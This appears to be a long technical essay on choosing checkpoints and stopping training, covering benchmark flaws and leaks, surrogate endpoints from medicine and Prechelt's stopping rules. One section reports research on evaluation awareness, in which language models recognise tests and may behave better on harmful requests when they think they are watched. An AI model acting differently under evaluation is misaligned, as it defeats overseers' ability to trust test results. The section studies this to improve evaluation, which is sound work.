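On Colored MNIST, IRM beats ordinary training by 11.7 points when models are selected using the hidden domain (the oracle), but falls slightly behind when they are selected using only the training domains. Tuning IRM on the hidden domain and ordinary training on the training domains would make IRM appear 18 points better. When all methods were selected the same way, none beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method for unseen domains is incomplete until its designers say how to select a model.

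Leaving out whole domains did worse than using the training domains, even though it should best suit a claim about new domains. Most of the gap comes from Colored MNIST. Without that collection, the gap for ordinary training shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. The small number of domains may also matter. Several of the collections have only four, so after one is hidden the average covers only three, and each network being scored has trained on one fewer domain than the final network will. A team with ten programs should expect similar problems.

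Six years later, Apicella and colleagues found that no held-out criterion was best everywhere. Their result shows that the selection method matters even when the test data come from the same source as the training data.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

Later in 2020, D'Amour and colleagues described a problem that remains even when the team selects carefully. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many different learners that do about equally well on held-out data. These learners may behave differently in use, and the held-out score would not show the difference.

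Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic in which β is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and only this difference can be estimated from early data. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early weeks equally well and would score equally on held-out days from those weeks. But the standard equations imply that about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak under the first pair and about 4.5 percent under the second. More early data would not help distinguish the pairs, just as Lu's third question did not help when it added no new direction.

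Neural networks that score almost the same on held-out examples can differ more on unfamiliar kinds of examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On ordinary held-out images, accuracy averaged 75.9 percent with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, it averaged 19.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks would do better. They also trained ten networks to detect eye disease from photographs of the retina, and their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test.

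This seems to conflict with Recht and colleagues' finding that new images barely changed the order of models. But their models covered a decade of progress and differed by many points of accuracy, while D'Amour and colleagues deliberately compared models with nearly equal scores. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data on mostly British people. The predictors' results on a British test set had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with their results on a non-British one.

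Checkpoints late in a training run also tend to have nearly equal held-out scores. D'Amour and colleagues compared separate runs, not checkpoints of one run, so their figures don't apply directly here. Still, a flat held-out score is weak evidence that behaviour in use has stopped changing. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behaviour the application needs. If the repair team most fears damage to customers' records, it might use a separate set of jobs on database code.

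### Leaked items and faulty tests

A held-out set from a suitable source can still be a bad test, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark very like the repair team's. Its 500 problems are real fault reports from at most 12 open-source Python projects. A model sees the report and the code, and must write a patch that passes hidden tests. Three engineers checked each problem before the benchmark was released in 2024. It became a standard measure of progress, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting it.

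OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, or 27.6 percent of the set, choosing those that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of those audited. In 35.5 percent, the tests passed only fixes written in a particular way. For example, one problem's tests imported a function called get_annotation, which was not named in the fault report, so many correct patches failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that were not in the report, and the remaining 5.1 percent had various other flaws.

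The 59.4 percent applies only to the audited sample, which was made up of problems that models often fail. Tests that reject correct patches make models fail, so they are overrepresented in such a sample. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, which is 16.4 percent of the full 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362.

If no learner could solve those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent. The best reported score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. Near that limit, a learner can keep improving while its score stays flat, so a patience rule would stop it too early.

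Leaks, by contrast, raise scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem to find out what they remembered. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the report for some problems. Leaked knowledge can also help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the report did not clearly ask for. Those problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the whole six-month rise. The audit does not establish how much of that rise came from leaks.

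A fixed set of faulty tests lowers every checkpoint's score by a similar amount, at least until the score nears the ceiling. Leaked test items are more likely to mislead the stopping decision if they are in the current run's training data, because the learner may memorize them better with each pass. The score then keeps rising after real skill has stopped improving.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder leaks. But a later OpenAI audit found serious flaws in about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. So a team probably shouldn't rely on a newer public benchmark to avoid these problems. It can write private items or use faults reported after the training data ends, and it should have engineers inspect a random sample of passes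 as well as failures.

### Learners that recognise a test

Even private and correct items can mislead if the learner behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models could distinguish records of conversations and coding sessions from tests (413 records) from those from real use (333 records). Each model's score was the probability that it ranked a random test record as more test-like than a random real-use record, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

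Some of this may come from the models recognizing style. Li and colleagues found that 11.25 percent of the variance in the models' judgments of real-use records depended on which model produced the record. They corrected for this only partly, so small differences between models don't mean much.

Recognising a test when asked is also different from doing so unprompted. Li and colleagues write that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of some runs in 2025. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. This rise is especially worrying for a stopping decision. If recognising a test improves behaviour on it, and recognition grows during training, the held-out score will rise for a reason that does not carry over to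 use.

The evidence that recognition changes behaviour is weaker. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open-weight models. Only 24 recognised tests better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, against 0.819 for people. Several models seemed to recognise tests by their format. When the researchers rewrote real requests in benchmark format and test requests in casual language, some models that had done well fell to about chance.

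Nayan and colleagues also gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. Without an introduction, the models complied 18.0 percent of the time on average. Compliance fell to 13.2 percent when the prompt mentioned a grader and to 12.2 percent when it described the situation as real, so being told about a test was not the only thing that improved the models' behaviour. Calling the situation hypothetical made little difference on average, but it raised compliance by 30 points in one model. Only one of 15 correlations between measures of awareness and its effects was significant. A team therefore can't correct a safety score by measuring how well its learner recognises tests. It can make the test harder to recognise, most obviously by using jobs from actual use, as long as the test environment does not reveal that it is a test.

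### Whether a fixed test says anything about changed conditions

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that a fixed benchmark can never show how a model will perform once conditions change. This is a more basic objection, which would apply even to a clean test that no learner could recognise. It is part of their case that artificial general intelligence is impossible, but it does not depend on that conclusion.

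Every held-out score rests on the assumption that the test cases and the future cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this is false wherever human behaviour is involved, because the processes are *non-ergodic*, meaning that the average over one long history need not match the average over all the histories that could have occurred. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth over all possible players grows by 5 percent a round. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so almost every player's wealth shrinks towards zero. If the world in which a model is used works like this, they argue, past data are never an adequate sample of the future. A benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score on it is no evidence of performance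 on a different distribution.

The logic is right that no test result can rule out customers later sending mostly jobs on which the assistant fails. But the repair team can still support a claim about the jobs customers have already sent. Suppose customers sent 40,000 jobs in September. The team freezes a checkpoint, draws 200 of those jobs at random, and finds that the checkpoint solves 64 percent of them. The team can then claim, with 95 percent confidence, that this checkpoint would solve between 57 and 71 percent of all the September jobs. The random draw justifies this margin, however irregular the process that produced the jobs.

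To estimate October's results from September's, the team must assume how much the jobs will change, and it can express that assumption as a number. Suppose that a share q of October's jobs are of a new kind, that the assistant fails on all of them, and that the rest are like September's. Then, taking the low end of the September range, the assistant still solves at least (1 − q) × 57 percent of all jobs. If q is 10 percent, that is 51 percent. If the team needs the assistant to solve half of all jobs, it can tolerate a q of up to about 12 percent. The team can't learn q from any September test, but it can draw a fresh sample in October to check whether its decision still holds.

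Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed benchmarks do not show that a capability is absent, and that testing on tasks created after a model's training is a partial remedy. But they doubt that any method could show a model to be reliable under continuing change. Whether they are right about a particular use depends on how regular the changes are, and the evidence is mixed. Accuracy on Recht and colleagues' new images fell by a fairly predictable amount, while results for D'Amour and colleagues' genetic predictors hardly carried over from one population to the other. A team that retests every month can treat each month as a task and estimate the variation between months. But a year of testing gives it only 12 observations, and it must still assume that the next month will be like those. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such assumptions untestable and compare them to scientific theories, which nobody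 can prove but can survive many attempts to refute them.

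## Checking the surrogate against the true objective

The repair team's score counts repairs that pass the program's tests, whether or not they last, even when it is computed on a random sample of customers' jobs. Suppose the team can have a few hundred repairs followed up for a month. These follow-ups are too few and too slow to guide every check of the run, so their best use is to find out how far the team can trust the test score.

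### Agreement across models and within a run

A release decision requires a surrogate whose values are close to those of J, while choosing a checkpoint or deciding when to stop requires one that ranks the checkpoints of one run correctly. Often, people have only measured whether the surrogate ranks different models correctly, because finished models are easier to collect than saved checkpoints. Of the three kinds of agreement, this is the least useful for deciding when to stop.

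The figures below are invented. They show five finished models and the four checks of the repair team's run.

| Learner | Jobs solved (surrogate) | Repairs that last a month (J) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 22% | 8 |
| Model B | 40% | 31% | 9 |
| Model C | 50% | 38% | 12 |
| Model D | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| Model E | 70% | 55% | 15 |
| Check 1 | 58% | 50% | 8 |
| Check 2 | 61% | 52% | 9 |
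| Check 3 | 63% | 49% | 14 |
| Check 4 | 64% | 46% | 18 |

The correlation between the surrogate and J is above 0.99 across the five models, and 0.97 with the four checkpoints included. Within the run, however, it is −0.63, and J peaks at check 2 while the surrogate is still rising. A straight line through the five models predicts J at every checkpoint to within five points. An error of that size hardly affects the order of the models, because they differ so much, but it is large compared with the six points by which J varies in the whole run.

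### What happened with heart drugs

Medical researchers have worried about surrogates for much longer. A trial that measures deaths needs many patients and several years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a famous case in which drugs improved the surrogate but increased deaths. After a heart attack, some patients have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart and are a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and CAST tested whether suppressing them would also prevent sudden death. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports on patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on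 either drug died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), according to NEJM Journal Watch. According to the trial's conclusions, reproduced in *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), the mechanism behind the extra deaths is unknown.

### Prentice's criterion

CAST's first results came out in 1989. In the same year, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a measurement should count as a surrogate only if a test for "no difference between the treatments" on that measurement is also a valid test for no difference on the true endpoint. He turned this into two conditions. The surrogate must predict the true endpoint, and once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment must tell us nothing more about the true endpoint. Prentice wrote the second condition for rates of death or disease over time. For outcomes that are simply good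 or bad it becomes

P(Y | S, x) = P(Y | S),

where x is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the true outcome.

To apply this to a training run, treat each checkpoint as a treatment. Let s be the share of jobs on which a checkpoint passes the tests, a the share of its passing repairs that last, and b the share of its failing repairs that would have lasted anyway. Then

J = a·s + b·(1 − s).

Prentice's condition requires a, the share of passing repairs that last, and b, the share of failing repairs that last, to each stay constant across checkpoints. The share of all repairs that last is J = b + (a − b)·s, where s is the share that pass. If the condition holds and a is greater than b, J rises whenever s rises.

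*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes this standard as probably unrealistic. Weaker conditions are enough if the team only wants to know that J has not gone down. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three, taken from earlier work by Parast and colleagues. For pass-or-fail jobs, the conditions are that passing repairs last more often than failing ones, that s has not fallen, and that neither a nor b has fallen.

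So the team should use its true judgements to check whether a and b are falling. In the invented run, if failing repairs never last, a falls from 86 percent at check 1 to 72 percent at check 4. The rise in s from 58 to 64 percent could have offset a fall in a to 78 percent, but not to 72 percent.

### The surrogate paradox

Following up only the repairs that passed can fail, although it would take less work. The reason is the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment does harm even though it improves the surrogate and an improvement in the surrogate is good for patients on average.

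*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives a numerical example from other statisticians, modelled on the heart drugs. The example has two types of patient that nobody can tell apart. The drug affects survival only by suppressing extra beats. Each arrow in the table shows how a figure changes.

| Patients | Beats suppressed: no drug → drug | Good outcome: not suppressed → suppressed | Good outcome: no drug → drug |
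|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (30%) | 98% → 79% | 0% → 98% | 96.0% → 77.4% |
| Type 2 (70%) | 2% → 99% | 98% → 99% | 98.0% → 99.0% |
| All | 30.8% → 93.0% | 68.6% → 98.7% | 97.4% → 92.5% |

The drug raises the rate of suppression by 62 percentage points, and suppression raises the rate of good outcomes by 30 points, but the drug lowers the rate of good outcomes by 5 points. Nearly all of the extra suppression is in type 2 patients, who would have been fine without it. Type 1 patients need suppression, but the drug makes it less common among them.

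Suppose a doctor followed up only the patients whose beats were suppressed. The figures imply good outcomes for 98.0 percent of those without the drug and 98.7 percent of those with it, so the drug would look slightly beneficial. Among patients whose beats were not suppressed, the rates are 97 percent without the drug and 10 percent with it. The repair team could make the same mistake by following up only passes. Later training might add many passes on jobs where a failing patch would have done no harm, and lose a few on jobs where a failing patch destroys data. The team would find this out only by following up some failures too.

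Yin and colleagues prove that the paradox can't occur if suppression has a large enough effect on the outcome. If the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, their threshold for that effect depends only on both groups' surrogate results and the untreated group's true outcomes. In this example, the actual effect is 30 points, below the threshold of 37.

### What carries over to a training run

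Prentice warns that a surrogate is only valid for particular treatments. He suggests that blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. A team that has checked its test score on one training method should therefore check it again after changing the reward or the data. It should also check again late in training if all the true judgements came from early checkpoints.

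The distinction between models and checkpoints also has a close parallel in medicine, where a surrogate can predict which patients will do well without predicting which treatments will help. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that candidate surrogates usually predict patients' outcomes but less often predict the effects of treatments. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* describes how researchers test whether a surrogate predicts treatment effects. They plot the change in the surrogate against the change in the true endpoint, with one point for each trial. The repair team could do the same with one point for each training run, using the changes between an early and a late checkpoint. It would need several runs, because pairs of checkpoints from a single run would mostly repeat the same information.

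The repair team has one advantage over a medical researcher because it can have every checkpoint attempt the same job, whereas a patient gets either the drug or the placebo.

Other parts of the theory carry over less well. Using the threshold in Yin and colleagues' result requires knowing the effect of changing the surrogate alone. A drug trial can estimate something like this, but it is hard to say what it would mean to make a patch pass its tests without changing the patch. Researchers also don't adjust a pill during a trial to improve the patients' readings, whereas training may adjust the learner thousands of times to raise the surrogate. This training can itself lower a and b, at a rate that depends on the angle between the direction that raises the surrogate and the direction that raises J.

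### How many true judgements a comparison takes

Suppose J is 60 percent at one checkpoint and 55 percent at another, and the team wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. With separate random jobs for each checkpoint, the standard formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

judgements per checkpoint, or about 3,060 in all. Five points is a fairly large difference between neighbouring checkpoints, and few teams can follow 3,060 repairs for a month.

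If both checkpoints attempt the same jobs, the number depends mainly on how often their outcomes differ. Let q be the share of jobs on which one checkpoint's repair lasts and the other's does not. The number of jobs is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − 0.05²) / 0.05².

| Share of jobs with different outcomes | Jobs needed | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 49% (no relation between the checkpoints) | 1,530 | 3,060 |
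| 25% | 780 | 1,550 |
| 15% | 460 | 930 |
| 10% | 310 | 610 |

If the later checkpoint loses 10 percent of jobs and gains 5 percent, q is 15 percent and pairing cuts the work by about 70 percent. Pairing saves more work when both checkpoints produce the same patch, because one judgement covers both. Unreliable judges reduce the benefit because they will sometimes give different verdicts on equally good patches.

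Spreading a small number of judgements evenly over the run makes every comparison weak. With q at 15 percent, 600 judgements on two checkpoints can detect a difference of about 6 points four times out of five. If the same 600 are spread over six checkpoints, the detectable difference between any two rises to about 10 points. The team can start with two checkpoints that are far apart, such as the latest one and one from when the surrogate began to flatten. If J is clearly higher at the later checkpoint, the surrogate at least gave the right direction of change over that stretch. If J is lower or about the same, the peak may lie between them, and the team can use its remaining judgements there.

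Finding no clear difference on the true objective doesn't refute the surrogate. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulates cancer screening trials, with advanced-stage cancer as the surrogate for death from cancer. The chance of detecting an effect was 76 percent on the surrogate and 37 percent on deaths. So even when a surrogate is valid, a trial large enough to detect an improvement on it will often be too small to confirm one on the true endpoint.

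### Correcting the surrogate with a few true labels

For a claim about the level of J, the team can combine its few true judgements with a large number of test scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple way to do it. Let f be the surrogate result on a job (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and Y the true result. The team has f alone for N jobs, and both f and Y for another n. The estimate of J is

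(mean of f on the N jobs) − (mean of f − Y on the n jobs).

The subtracted term is the average amount by which the surrogate overstates the truth. The 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √( σ²(f − Y) / n + σ²(f) / N ),

where σ² stands for the variance of the quantity in brackets.

Suppose the assistant passes 64 percent of 5,000 jobs, and that the team follows up another 200 with these results:

| | Repair lasts | Repair doesn't last | Total |
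|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 96 | 34 | 130 |
| Tests fail | 4 | 66 | 70 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The surrogate was too high on 34 of the 200 jobs with true results and too low on 4, so it overstates J by 30/200, or 15 points. The estimate is therefore 64 − 15 = 49 percent. The variance of f − Y is 0.1675 and that of f is 0.2304, which gives a margin of 5.8 points. From the 200 true results alone, the team would have estimated 50 percent with a margin of 6.9 points. Adding the 5,000 surrogate scores improves precision as much as about 83 extra follow-ups would. The gain is modest because the tests and the true outcome disagree on 19 percent of jobs.

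With a worse surrogate, the correction can add more noise than it removes. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies f by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and a suitable λ keeps its variance no higher than that of the true labels alone. In this example, setting λ to 0.65 would reduce the margin to 5.3 points.

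The method needs no assumption about how good the surrogate is, but both sets of jobs must be random samples from the same source, so the team can't use only the repairs that customers complained about. It also can't apply the 15-point correction to a later checkpoint, because the correction may have changed. In the invented run above, it would have grown from 8 points to 18. To compare two checkpoints, the team can apply the same formula to the differences between them, using true judgements of both.

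### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that pass

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with expert judgement on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI audited. Four active maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing who or what had written them, and decided whether they would accept each one into the project.

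The maintainers' standards were noisy, as they accepted only 68 percent of 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, but the adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, but others broke other code or didn't fix the fault.

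This is strong evidence against treating the benchmark score as an absolute measure. The evidence on whether the score ranks models correctly is weaker. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60 out of 95 tasks, while the maintainers' acceptance rate barely improved. Across all five models, the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but METR regards this as weak evidence. If one model is left out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. These are also separate models, the newest from 2025, rather than checkpoints of one run.

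METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. Maintainers checked a few of these patches and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 faults, though with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as 19 percent. OpenAI's audit found many tests that reject correct patches, but it looked at the hardest problems. METR gave each model one attempt with no feedback, so its results don't show that the models couldn't write acceptable patches.

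### When the base model improves and the tuned model gets worse

The clearest case of a wrong stopping point within a run comes from language models. Developers first *pretrain* a model on a huge amount of text, then *fine-tune* it on a smaller set, for instance to follow instructions. During pretraining, they can measure the base model, but the fine-tuned model that people will use doesn't exist yet.

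For *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a small open model. The base model kept improving on every benchmark up to 3 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). After fine-tuning on instruction-following conversations, the 3-trillion-token model did up to 3 percent worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token model, and about 2 percent worse on some standard benchmarks. It was roughly level with the 1.5-trillion-token model. A patience rule based on the base model's score would not have stopped training before 3 trillion tokens.

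Springer and colleagues explain this by models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues. They trained much smaller models for different lengths of time, added the same amount of random noise to their weights, and found that the noise did more damage to the models trained longer. At first the base model improves faster than the damage grows, but later the damage grows faster, so performance after adding noise peaks and then declines. The curve has the same shape as J in Chen and colleagues' toy model. More noise, or a higher learning rate in fine-tuning, makes the peak come earlier. The right time to stop pretraining therefore depends on how the developers plan to change the model afterwards.

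The effect may not be general. Under the same fine-tuning, Springer and colleagues did not see it in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and when they tuned OLMo-1B to handle images, its score on the image task didn't fall. The OLMo-1B checkpoints also came from a single run in which the learning rate changed over time, though the experiments with smaller models avoided this problem. Still, a developer can check for the effect during pretraining with a modest amount of compute, by fine-tuning a few saved checkpoints and comparing the results.

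### A ceiling from better measurements

A team might also use hard-to-obtain measurements to set an upper limit on the score it should believe. Bartlett, Bossenbroek and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Invasive or More Direct Measurements Can Provide an Objective Early-Stopping Ceiling*, with a network that distinguishes diabetic from healthy mice using ultrasound recordings of blood flow. They also had measurements from a probe inside each mouse's heart. Their premise is that an outside measurement can't contain more information about the heart than a direct one. A network trained on the probe data reached 97.2 percent accuracy, and a much simpler statistical model reached 97.1 percent, so they took 97 percent as the highest accuracy that any heart measurement could support.

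By this argument, if the ultrasound network exceeds 97 percent on its training data, it must be memorising individual recordings. Stopping there would have ended training at about epoch 120 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The error on held-out data began to rise at about epoch 100, so the ceiling worked quite well here. Six standard stopping rules, applied to the same run, stopped between epochs 54 and 629.

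But four of those six rules chose networks that scored between 97.5 and 97.9 percent on mice the network had never seen. Either these scores were lucky or 97 percent is not a true limit. The limit came from 77 mice, and heartbeats from the same mouse are not independent, so an error of a percentage point either way wouldn't be surprising. The limit can also be too high to help. If the ultrasound recordings could only support 90 percent accuracy, the network would start memorising well before it reached 97, so Bartlett and colleagues suggest setting the limit somewhat lower when the indirect measurement probably loses information, though they don't give a way to work out how much lower.

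## Rules for stopping on a held-out score

The repair team's follow-ups are too slow to guide every check, so the team still needs a rule for ending the run based on the test score.

### The basic procedure

The standard procedure has four steps, which Prechelt, in *Early Stopping*, described in the late 1990s:

1. Split the training data into a training set and a held-out set, for example two to one.
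2. Train only on the training set, and measure the error on the held-out set at intervals, for example every fifth epoch.
3. Stop as soon as the held-out error is higher than at the previous check.
4. Keep the network from that previous check.

The procedure assumes that the held-out error falls and then rises. Early in training, most of the error comes from how little the network has learned. Later the network starts to fit chance patterns in its training examples (*overfitting*), so its error on new examples grows while its training error keeps falling. Wang, Venkatesh and Judd (1993), in *Optimal Stopping and Effective Machine Complexity in Learning*, proved that for a simple class of networks with fixed input weights, stopping before the training error reaches its minimum gives better results on new examples.

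Stopping early helps most when examples are scarce. In *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, Amari, Murata and colleagues found that with very many examples the gain is small, even when the best stopping time is known. But scarce examples are also the hardest to hold out. As *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) explains, a small held-out set gives a noisy estimate, and a large one takes away data the network could have learned from. Prechelt suggests using the split only to find a good stopping time, then putting the held-out examples back and retraining from scratch, though this leaves no held-out examples to check the final network. Some methods avoid the split, such as *GRADSTOP* (2025), which uses only the gradients that training already computes.

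Step 3 stops too early on most real curves. In Prechelt's example, the held-out error has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400. The lowest is at epoch 205, and a rule that stops at the first rise would never reach it. But training to epoch 400 takes about seven times as long as stopping shortly after the first deep minimum (at epoch 45), and it lowers the held-out error by only 1.1 percent.

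Developers often use the hasty rule for gradient boosting, which builds a predictor by adding small decision trees one at a time. They stop when a new tree raises the held-out error. *Lassoed Tree Boosting* (Schuler, Li and van der Laan, 2023) proves that, for its version of the method, this kind of stopping does not slow the rate at which the error shrinks as the training sample grows. The theorem concerns very large samples, so it doesn't guarantee that the rule finds the best number of trees for a particular dataset.

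### Prechelt's three families

A more patient rule has to distinguish a temporary rise from the start of overfitting. Prechelt considers three ways to do this. Let E_va(t) be the held-out error after epoch t, and E_opt(t) the lowest held-out error up to then. The *generalization loss* is the percentage by which the present error exceeds the best so far:

GL(t) = 100 × (E_va(t) / E_opt(t) − 1).

The rule GL_α stops training when GL(t), the percentage by which the current held-out error exceeds the lowest so far, is greater than α. Suppose the lowest error so far is 0.200 and the current error is 0.206. Then GL = 100 × (0.206 / 0.200 − 1) = 3.0. Rules with thresholds of 1 and 2 would already have stopped training, because the error has passed 0.202 and 0.204. A rule with a threshold of 5 would not have, because it requires an error above 0.210.

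The second family also considers how fast the network is still learning. Prechelt assumes that a rise is more likely to be temporary if the training error is still falling quickly. He measures recent progress over a strip of k epochs, with k = 5 in his experiments:

P_k(t) = 1000 × (average training error in the strip / lowest training error in the strip − 1).

The rule PQ_α stops training when GL(t) / P_k(t) is greater than α. If the last five training errors were 0.104, 0.103, 0.102, 0.101 and 0.100, their average is 0.102 and P is 20. With GL at 3.0, the quotient is 0.15, which is below all the thresholds Prechelt tried (0.5 to 3). If progress had been slower, with training errors of 0.1004, 0.1003, 0.1002, 0.1001 and 0.1000, P would be 2 and the quotient 1.5. The rules with thresholds 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would then stop training, although the held-out errors are the same in both cases.

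The third family, UP_s, stops when the held-out error has risen at the end of s successive strips, regardless of the size of the rises. If the errors at the ends of the strips are 0.200, 0.203 and 0.206, UP_2 stops the run. If they are 0.200, 0.207, 0.204 and 0.206, it doesn't, because the fall to 0.204 restarts the count. A patience of 3 would stop this second run, since none of the last three checks beat 0.200.

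None of the three conditions is certain to occur, so Prechelt also stops a run when P falls below 0.1 or after 3,000 epochs. Whichever rule ends the run, he keeps the network that had the lowest held-out error.

### What the slower rules gained

Prechelt tested 14 of these rules on 12 real-world problems with between 214 and 7,200 examples each. He used 12 network designs, three splits of each dataset and three runs per combination, for a total of 1,296 runs. For every run he recorded where each rule would have stopped. The table shows seven of the rules. Training time and test error are relative to GL_2, and the last column counts the runs in which the rule reached the lowest held-out error of all 14.

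| Rule | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP_2 | 0.77 | 1.024 | 58.7% |
| GL_1 | 0.82 | 1.010 | 68.0% |
| GL_2 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72.3% |
| UP_4 | 1.57 | 0.997 | 66.6% |
| GL_5 | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77.2% |
| PQ_3 | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80.0% |
| UP_8 | 3.26 | 0.988 | 75.9% |

Switching from UP_2 to PQ_3 lowers the test error by about 4 percent and takes about four times as much training. Much of that training only confirms the choice of checkpoint. With PQ_3, training continued on average for about twice as long again after reaching the checkpoint that would be kept. PQ_3 still missed the lowest held-out error in one run out of five.

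A rule's speed mattered more than its family. Prechelt recommends fast rules unless a small improvement is worth a lot of extra training. He prefers GL for a developer who plans to train several networks and keep the best, because it finds the lowest error more often than other rules of similar speed. For a single run, he recommends UP, or PQ if the network overfits very little.

All the GL rules did badly on one problem, "building". One of its three splits was chronological, and all the other splits in the experiment were random. Prechelt doesn't test whether the chronological split caused the poor results, but this sort of difference between training and held-out data can easily make early readings misleading.

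The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Prechelt's largest network had two hidden layers, with 16 and 8 units, and he used only one training algorithm. He expected similar behaviour on problems of similar size and difficulty, but the tradeoff he measured, 4 percent better generalization for four times the training time, may be quite different for a modern network.

### Patience and fixed budgets today

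Patience rules are now a standard option in commercial services. Together AI, which trains models for customers, offers one for fine-tuning. In an example from its documentation, a customer orders 120 steps of training with a patience of 2. The held-out loss is lowest at step 48 and the next two checks don't improve on it, so the job stops at step 72. The customer receives the checkpoint from step 48 and a refund for the 48 steps that did not run, but still pays for the 24 steps it took to establish that the loss had stopped improving.

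Patience is measured in checks, so the number of steps it allows depends on how often the checks run. In the example they seem to be 12 steps apart. If they were 24 steps apart and step 48 was still the best, the same patience would end the job at step 96. If they were two steps apart, two unlucky readings could end the job within four steps of a good one. Together AI advises customers to request enough checks to detect a plateau, but a customer who requests more should usually raise the patience too.

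Developers' budgets for text and computing usually determine how long a large language model is pretrained. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes three procedures, which are to train for a set time and keep the last model, to train for a set time and keep the best one, or to let the held-out error determine the length. Pretraining is mostly closest to the first. According to *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), most large language models go through their data only about once. Nearly every batch of text is therefore new to the model, so the training loss behaves much like a held-out loss, and there may be no overfitting for a patience rule to detect. Springer and colleagues' experiments showed that the base model's loss can keep improving after the best point for later fine-tuning, so a budget is not a safe substitute for measuring how well the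 model performs in its intended use.

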